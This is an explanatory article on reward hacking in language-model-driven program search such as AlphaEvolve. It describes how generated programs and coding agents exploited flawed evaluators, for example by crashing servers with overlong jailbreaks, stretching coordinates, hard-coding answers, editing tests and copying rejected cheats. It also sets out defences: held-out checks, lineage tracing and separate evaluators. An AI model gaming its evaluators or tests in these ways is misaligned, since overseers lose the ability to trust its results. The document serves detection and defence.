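| Probe | Overall test error | Missed attacks in long prompts | Missed jailbreaks |
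|---|---|---|---|
| Attention probe at the start | 3.53% | 87.88% | 2.40% |
| Early AlphaEvolve design | 2.87% | 7.79% | 42.28% |
| Final AlphaEvolve design | 2.53% | 4.76% | 11.28% |

Both new designs were far better at finding attacks in long prompts, so the overall gain was real. But the early design missed more than 40 per cent of known jailbreaks, while the probe it descended from had missed hardly any. The designs may have traded one ability for another, which needn't be an exploit. Still, the result shows how much a search can damage a quality that its evaluator doesn't measure, even while its programs get better at the main task.

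A clear exploit appeared in the other project, where AlphaEvolve improved a prompt for generating jailbreaks. In early runs, it sometimes produced jailbreaks so long that they crashed the servers running the target model, and the evaluator counted the missing responses as successful attacks. Kramár and colleagues mitigated the problem by counting missing responses as failures.

Making a text very long is an exploit that works with almost any jailbreak. If candidates shared a server, a crash caused by one could also leave the others without responses. Under the first rule, they would all have appeared successful, as with the deleted target files that Lehman and colleagues describe. Under the new rule, a crash could instead make good candidates fail. Separate islands would not prevent either outcome unless they also had separate servers.

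Kramár and colleagues report that surprising failures of this kind were common. They liken the crash exploit to one in the mathematical experiments of Georgiev and colleagues, which also used AlphaEvolve and relied on safeguards in the evaluator. Users still had to close the loopholes themselves, despite any variety that AlphaEvolve's database maintained.

Variety in the prompts had side effects too. One prompt for the probe search asked the model for a crazy idea that nobody else would have. Late in the search, the best programs contained comments about obscure concepts such as "Holographic Attention". The design had grown from a simple probe with one extra step into one with complicated gating and regularisation. Kramár and colleagues suggest balancing the variety of the model's replies against the risk of such excesses. It is also harder for a person to spot an exploit in code that is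 hard to understand.

### Checks that are easy to make and easy to forget

Exploits can also threaten searches whose results are easy to verify. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let the Barbarians In*, tested OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and GEPA on ten problems in computer systems. They describe all three as having island-based populations. They argue that computer systems research suits automated search because correctness is usually easy to check. For example, it is easy to test whether a scheduler has assigned every task.

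In the study by Oved and colleagues, a schedule with only 3 of 300 transactions shows that someone still has to include the right test in the evaluator. Adding islands can't supply a missing test, because every island uses the same evaluator.

The three systems that Cheng and colleagues compared treat incorrect programs differently. ShinkaEvolve builds only on programs that have passed a correctness check, while OpenEvolve has no such check. A check can stop broken programs from becoming parents, but only if its definition of correct excludes them. CacheCraft's exploit ran without errors and returned a list of genuine token positions, so a check that tested only those two things would have passed it.

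One experiment varied only the diversity of the starting programs. The task was to reorder a table so that a language model could reuse more of its earlier work. The score never rose above 0.74 when every island started from the same published algorithm, but one island reached 0.7755 when they started from structurally different programs. This is good evidence that varied starting points can improve a search. However, the experiment measured scores, which an undetected exploit would also have raised.

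### Small edits and full rewrites

Cheng and colleagues advise researchers to prevent exploits by restricting edits. Researchers can restrict an edit's size or its location, and CacheCraft provides evidence on both.

Having the model make small edits offers limited protection against exploits. In CacheCraft, the model proposed changes to parts of a program instead of writing a new one, and the exploit required removing just five characters. Adding the line that multiplies every coordinate by 10 would also be a small edit.

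Limiting the size of edits could still reduce exploits that arise when the model leaves something out. Suppose a program has 30 lines, one of which contains the slice, and the model omits the slice once in every 1,000 times it writes that line. A full rewrite always includes the line, so one new program in 1,000 has the exploit. An edit that replaces three random lines includes it one time in ten, so only one new program in 10,000 has the exploit. This reduction doesn't apply to exploits that need an additional line, because the model can add one in either format.

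This is in tension with diversity because designers often use full rewrites to get more varied programs. MadEvolve requests a complete new program about 30 per cent of the time by default, so that the search can move far from its current solution. In the example with 30 lines, that mixture would produce the exploit about 3.7 times as often as small edits alone. Whether real searches behave this way depends on how often models accidentally omit a line compared with how often they add a harmful one.

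Restricting where the model could edit would have stopped the exploit in CacheCraft's long run, if the software had enforced the restriction. The researchers propose that OpenEvolve should reject any edit outside the marked region, a change of about ten lines, and that the prompt should tell the model about the markers. In the shorter runs, however, the function with the slice was editable, so the restriction would have helped only if the researchers had realised in advance that this function needed protecting.

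### How many runs a real test would need

An exploit can win even in a diverse population. Searches with nine and 12 islands, and a grid on each island, ranked an exploit first. These cases don't show whether diversity makes this less likely, because nobody ran the same search with the same faulty evaluator and a single population.

Such a comparison would need many runs. Suppose an exploit wins 40 per cent of searches with one population and 20 per cent with separate islands. The first figure matches the share in CacheCraft's five shorter runs. Researchers would need about 80 runs of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. On the table-reordering task, one run of 100 iterations took Cheng and colleagues about an hour and cost at most $20, so 160 runs would cost up to $3,200. A CacheCraft run would cost far more, because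 every evaluation requires a language model to answer questions.

The test would also have to record how many islands or cells still held programs that did not exploit the evaluator. CacheCraft's results for its shorter runs give the best program of each run, but not this count. A search that ends with an exploit on one island and legitimate programs on eleven others is in a much better position than one with exploits on every island, even though both have the same top score.

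Published cases also omit exploits that nobody noticed and, as Lehman observed, those that researchers patch and never mention. CacheCraft's exploit was conspicuous because it kept every token and matched the uncompressed score. A more modest version could keep 20 per cent of the tokens instead of the permitted 12. The researchers' best legitimate policy scores about 85 at 12 per cent and 92.9 at 20 per cent, so breaking the limit this way would have gained it about eight points. A score of 92.9 is still below the uncompressed 95.7, so without a check on the number of tokens, it could have passed for a real improvement.

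## How can a diverse population help to find and remove an exploit?

Diversity is more useful when a separate test can identify exploits, because the search can then continue from lineages without them. The procedure below combines steps that different groups already use, but nobody appears to have published a test of the whole procedure.

### Checking every island's best program

Suppose a search on the four-points task has five islands, and its evaluator doesn't check that the points lie in the square. The user pauses the search, so that migration can't spread programs any further, and runs a held-out check on each island's best program. The check is separate code that tests whether the points lie in the square and then measures the distances.

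| Island | Score of its best program | Held-out check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.8 | Fails, points outside the square |
| 2 | 9.1 | Fails, points outside the square |
| 3 | 0.97 | Passes with 0.97 |
| 4 | 0.95 | Passes with 0.95 |
| 5 | 0.92 | Passes with 0.92 |

Checking only the overall winner would have revealed the flaw, but not that three islands have good programs without the exploit. On islands 1 and 2, the user can check programs in order of rank until one passes. In a MAP-Elites grid, the user has to check the elite in every cell.

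The held-out check needs different scoring code, not just different test data. A program that multiplies its coordinates by 10 would do so whether the test has five points or six. New data works better against programs that memorise the tests. *Harmony Harness* (2026) evolves the software around agents that repair security faults, and one variant achieved a perfect but misleading safety score on the tasks used in the search. Some variants were built on the assumption that every fault was of one type, and tasks with other types of fault would expose this.

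*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared ways to detect cheating by coding agents that could hard-code answers or edit test files. A language model that judged the code was highly effective in clear cases, and held-out tests added very little.

### Tracing the edit

To find where the failing program on island 1 acquired the exploit, the user next runs the held-out check on its ancestors, starting with the oldest. The winning chains that Pelleriti and colleagues examined were usually short, so this often takes only a few checks. In a long chain, it is quicker to check the middle program and then repeat with the half that contains the change. Halving a chain of 16 programs finds the first failure in four checks, provided no descendant lost the exploit and regained it.

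In the example, one ancestor scores 0.94 with both the evaluator and the held-out check. Its child scores 9.4 with the evaluator and fails the check. The edit that produced the child contains the line that multiplies the coordinates by 10. If the edit also made other changes, the user can undo the changes one at a time to see which one caused the higher score.

Finding a suspicious line in another program doesn't prove that the program uses the exploit. A legitimate program might multiply its coordinates by 10, work on a larger square and divide by 10 at the end. Code for a known exploit may also never run, or the program may be correct without it, so Hu and colleagues also required the program to fail under a stricter evaluator. That failure alone isn't proof either, because it may have an unrelated cause.

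### Copies that ancestry misses

Removing the first program with the exploit and all its descendants clears island 1, but the best program on island 2 comes from a different lineage. The mutation model added the exploit there after it was given the winner from island 1 as an inspiration program, so a family tree based on parents doesn't connect the two programs.

Recording more of a program's ancestry reveals some of these copies. The database in *Frontis-MA1* (2026) links a child to its main parent and to any other programs combined with that parent through crossover. This record can still miss code copied from programs that the model only read. In *AgenticEvolve* (2026), each island has an agent that can read any program in the archive, including those from other islands, so tracing these copies would require the system to record every program that each agent opens.

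These agents also keep one conversation going throughout the search, so an exploit can remain there after the system has deleted the program. Removing it completely would mean starting a new conversation.

Searching the code for the same edit finds copies of the exploit in programs with no recorded connection, but a model can express the exploit differently, for example by dividing the coordinates by 0.1. Comparing program structure helps find copies with superficial changes. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* parsed the editable parts of its archived programs to study the importance formulas and found 953 distinct versions. A similar scan could look for the missing slice, but it would have to cover the whole file, because in CacheCraft's long run the exploit was outside the editable part.

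Marking an exploit as rejected is a poor substitute for removing it, since agents in Vaid's experiments still copied rejected cheats. Telling the model in a note that the test was faulty lowered cheating from 86 to 44 per cent with GPT-4.1, but only from 95 to 81 per cent with GPT-5.6 Luna.

### Repairing, rescoring and resuming

The user then adds the missing boundary check to the evaluator and rescores the whole archive, including programs that nobody suspects. This catches reworded copies of the exploit and cases where the model found it independently.

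Rescoring can take little compute if the repair only adds a validity check, because programs that pass it keep their old scores. In CacheCraft, the system could have counted the tokens each policy kept on one prompt, without running the benchmark again. If the repair changes how the evaluator calculates the score, as MadEvolve's penalty for errors on large structures did, every program needs a full evaluation.

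Deleting all the descendants of an exploit can also discard real progress. The program that scores 9.8 on island 1 has a layout with a true score of 0.98, better than any program in the table that doesn't use an exploit. Removing the extra line recovers the layout. This works because selection continued to favour good layouts, which it wouldn't have done with a fixed-score exploit like CacheCraft's. A repaired program may contain a second exploit, so it also has to pass the held-out check.

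Each island can now resume from its own lineage. Islands 3, 4 and 5 continue unchanged, while islands 1 and 2 restart from their repaired programs or from their last ancestors without the exploit. Restarting both from island 3's best program would be simpler but leave three lineages instead of five. The user should also clear any prompts and pending replies that contain the exploit, so that it doesn't return.

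All of this requires access to old programs, which CacheCraft's researchers still had for its lost honest program. Grids and resets both discard programs, so the system needs a separate log of every program it evaluates.

Restarting a search is often easier than removing an exploit from its population. Bäuerle, Connors and colleagues (2026), in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, studied 11 mathematicians who had access to AlphaEvolve for three months and created more than 2,300 experiments. Exploits were frequent, and participants often watched a short exploratory run before restarting with a modified version. Restarting makes sense after an hour, but CacheCraft's long runs each took about seven days on a single GPU. Saving the lineages that don't use the exploit is much more valuable late in a run of that length.

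### Descriptors and score jumps as alarms

A descriptor can also alert the user to a possible exploit. The grid based on output width, described earlier, confines stretched layouts to a few cells, so a held-out check can run as soon as one of those cells fills. Other useful measurements include the number of violated constraints and the difference between the scores on two tests that should agree.

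Diversity helps by providing a comparison. If four islands produce layouts about 1 wide and the fifth produces one 10 wide, the difference stands out even to someone who has forgotten that the square has a limit. But a real discovery may also appear on only one island at first.

The code that measures the descriptor must not depend on anything the program can change. One mathematician reported that AlphaEvolve had created a new type of list whose length was defined differently. A descriptor that used this length would be based on a false value. Converting the output to plain numbers before measuring it would help prevent this.

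Disagreement between programs can also reveal faults. *BACE* (2026), which evolves programs and tests together, uses pairs of programs that both pass a test. A language model then writes a new test to expose a hidden fault in the weaker one. Programs from separate islands should make good pairs because they are less likely to share a fault. The method suits tasks with one correct output for each input, but in the four-points task, two programs can return different layouts without either being wrong.

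The simplest alarm is a sudden rise in the score. In the four-points task, a jump from 0.94 to 9.4 can't be a real improvement, but on a research problem, researchers may not know the true limit. Suppose a search has 20 large jumps and two come from exploits. An alarm on every large jump catches both, but the other 18 alerts are for real improvements. An alert should therefore lead to a check, not automatic removal. The alarm can also miss small exploits, which may cause no noticeable jump.

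Users of AlphaEvolve also found jumps in score hard to interpret. In a study by Bäuerle and colleagues, participants checked whether increases were small enough to be chance or rounding error, and sometimes let a search continue to see how other solutions developed. One participant couldn't tell a lucky configuration from an interesting new strategy.

*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* allows a rough comparison between a simple alarm and a full review. Its system, Vesper, used five islands to search for circle packings. In some versions, a second agent reviewed each program and kept suspected exploits out of the pool of parents. Without the reviewer, the highest raw scores exceeded 10 billion, so the researchers discarded every score above 3 afterwards. All four versions in the paper's table used GPT-5.2-Codex and the same token budget.

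| Version | Best score after removing exploits | Programs per run |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer, no access to past trials | 2.63599 | 338 |
| No reviewer, no access to past trials | 2.63599 | 452 |
| Reviewer, access to past trials | 2.63110 | 568 |
| No reviewer, access to past trials | 2.63599 | 742 |

These scores don't support the paper's conclusion that the reviewer improved results with this model. The searches with a reviewer produced about a quarter fewer programs and did no better. But each score is the best of only two runs, so the valid results without a reviewer might come from a run that exploits barely affected. A score limit of 3 would also miss an invalid packing that scored 2.64, which would look like a new record.

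### Islands with different evaluators

The procedure so far assumes that every island has the same evaluator. If each has its own, an exploit that works on one may fail on the others. Suppose only island 1 lacks the boundary check. A stretched program that scores 10 there is invalid on every other island, so as long as the new island rescores it on arrival, it can't displace anything.

Suppose each of three evaluators has a 30 per cent chance of containing a given flaw. If the chances are independent, the probability that all three have it is 0.3³, or 2.7 per cent. If the flaws always coincide, the probability is 30 per cent. If the evaluators share a common cause half the time and are independent otherwise, the probability is about 16 per cent.

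With independent evaluators, the chance that at least one of the three has the flaw rises to about 66 per cent. A system that returns the highest score from any island would therefore be more vulnerable than one with a single evaluator. The evaluators have to judge the final program together. A majority of them would have the flaw 21.6 per cent of the time, so requiring approval from all three protects much better than a majority vote, but it also rejects more good programs. If each evaluator independently rejects 5 per cent of good programs, the three together reject about 14 per cent.

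Independence is hard to achieve. If the task description doesn't mention the square, all three evaluators may omit the check. Asking different language models to write the evaluators wouldn't necessarily help. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often give the same answer when both are wrong, and that more accurate models agree more. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 per cent of the time, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. These results are a reason not to rely on the 2.7 per cent figure, although the tests didn't involve writing evaluators.

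Few experiments use different evaluators on different islands. The term "heterogeneous island model" usually means that the islands run different algorithms, which is how *Island-Based Evolutionary Computation with Diverse Surrogates and Adaptive Knowledge Transfer* (2025) defines it. Donaghy and Rastogi varied the language model between searches but kept the same simulation-based scoring.

In *Genetic Programming for Smart Phone Personalisation* (2014), Valencia, Haak and colleagues came closer to testing whether islands with different evaluators limit exploits. They used two phones as islands, each evolving programs from its own sensor readings. They note that a phone lying in the sun measures too high a temperature, which can bias evolution on that phone. Sharing programs between the phones cut the time to reach a good solution by up to two thirds. But they were testing speed, and no published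 experiment appears to have measured the effect of such islands on exploits.

### Choosing parents test by test

Lexicase selection uses several tests within one population instead of on separate islands. *Probabilistic Lexicase Selection* (2023) describes how it chooses each parent:

1. Put the tests in random order.
2. Keep only the programs with the best result on the first test.
3. Among those, keep only the best on the next test, and continue until one program remains.
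4. If several remain after the last test, choose one at random.

Suppose an evaluator has three tests and one is flawed. A program that exploits the flaw scores 10 on that test and 0 on the others, while an honest program scores 0.9 on all three. The exploiting program wins on average score, 3.3 to 0.9. Under lexicase selection, it wins only when the flawed test comes first, which happens a third of the time. With ten tests and one flaw, it wins a tenth of the time, even if its score on the flawed test rises from 10 to a million.

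Lexicase selection doesn't remove the exploit. It is known for keeping specialists, programs that do very well on some tests and badly on others, and this exploit is a specialist on the flawed test. *Lexicase Selection of Specialists* (2019) found that performance and diversity both declined when the method couldn't choose specialists. *Lexicase Selection Parameter Analysis* (2024) summarises earlier work that found more distinct patterns of errors with lexicase selection than with tournament selection.

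Lexicase selection offers no protection if all the tests share the flaw. CacheCraft's exploit, for example, would probably have done well on most of RULER's tasks. No published study appears to have tested lexicase selection against evaluator exploits.

### Google's guidance for AlphaEvolve

Google offers AlphaEvolve through its cloud service, where users write and run their own evaluators. Google Cloud's *Quantify the optimization target* tells them to give any incorrect program a failure score, however fast or efficient it is, and calls this hard gate on correctness the "primary defense" against gaming the metric. It also suggests using a measurement that takes little compute during the search and one that takes more to confirm the winners.

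According to the page, if the evaluator returns several scores, the database keeps the best program for each and selects parents from among these programs. The description by Novikov and colleagues doesn't include this detail. A program that exploits one score therefore need not displace the best programs on the others, although it could stay in the database as the best on the score it exploits.

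The advice on gates is inconsistent. Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* recommends soft penalties even for hard constraints, because a program that almost satisfies a constraint is more useful to the search than one that doesn't come close. For example, a program that passes four of five tests would score 0.8. The same page recommends scores of −10,000 or lower for programs that fail basic validation, and presents penalties of that size as a defence against exploits.

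In the four-points task, a soft penalty can stop one version of an exploit but be too small to stop another. Suppose the evaluator subtracts 1.5 times the layout's largest overshoot on any side of the square. Multiplying the corners' coordinates by 10 makes the layout overshoot by 9, so the score is 10 − 13.5 = −3.5 and the exploit fails. But if the program also centres the stretched layout on the square, the layout overshoots by only 4.5 on each side and scores 10 − 6.75 = 3.25.

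A compromise is to give invalid programs partial credit that always stays below the score of any valid program. In the four-points task, an invalid layout could score minus its overshoot, while every valid one scores at least 0. The search can then rank near misses above bad failures.

Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* recommends making penalties much larger if programs ignore a constraint, and validating the winning programs on held-out data after the experiment. It also recommends hiding the scoring code from the model, running each program twice to see whether its output changes, and checking that code outside the editable region is unchanged.

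Another recommended alarm flags any evaluation that finishes in microseconds, because the program has probably hard-coded its answer. In the four-points task, this alarm would also flag a legitimate and optimal program that simply outputs the four corners, since it would finish almost instantly.

### When the held-out check becomes a target

A held-out check becomes less useful each time its result influences the search. Suppose a check misses 5 per cent of exploits, independently of each other. It will probably catch a single exploit, but if the system tries 50 different ones and keeps any that pass, there is a 92 per cent chance that at least one program with an exploit gets through. Descendants of that program inherit the exploit, and the search begins to select for programs that exploit flaws in both the evaluator and the check.

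Diversity makes this worse because it supplies more candidates. If ten islands each have a different exploit, checking all ten champions gives a 40 per cent chance that at least one exploit passes. A user who then returns the highest-scoring program that passed could return an exploit.

The information can also leak through people. If a user repairs the evaluator after each failed check and resumes the search, the evaluator gradually becomes more like the check. Programs that pass the evaluator are then more likely to pass the check too, including those that exploit a flaw in both.

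*Evo-Bench* (2026), which tests how well language models improve the software around other agents, avoids this by separating the two uses. The model can get validation scores during the search, but each formal validation uses up one of its iterations. The held-out evaluation begins only after the model's chosen version is frozen, and none of the results go back to the model.

A program search could do the same with two checks. The user would run the first on every island's best program whenever an alarm goes off, and save the second for the program chosen at the end. If that program failed, a careful user would test the runner-up with a new check, because reusing the second one would be a second attempt at passing it.
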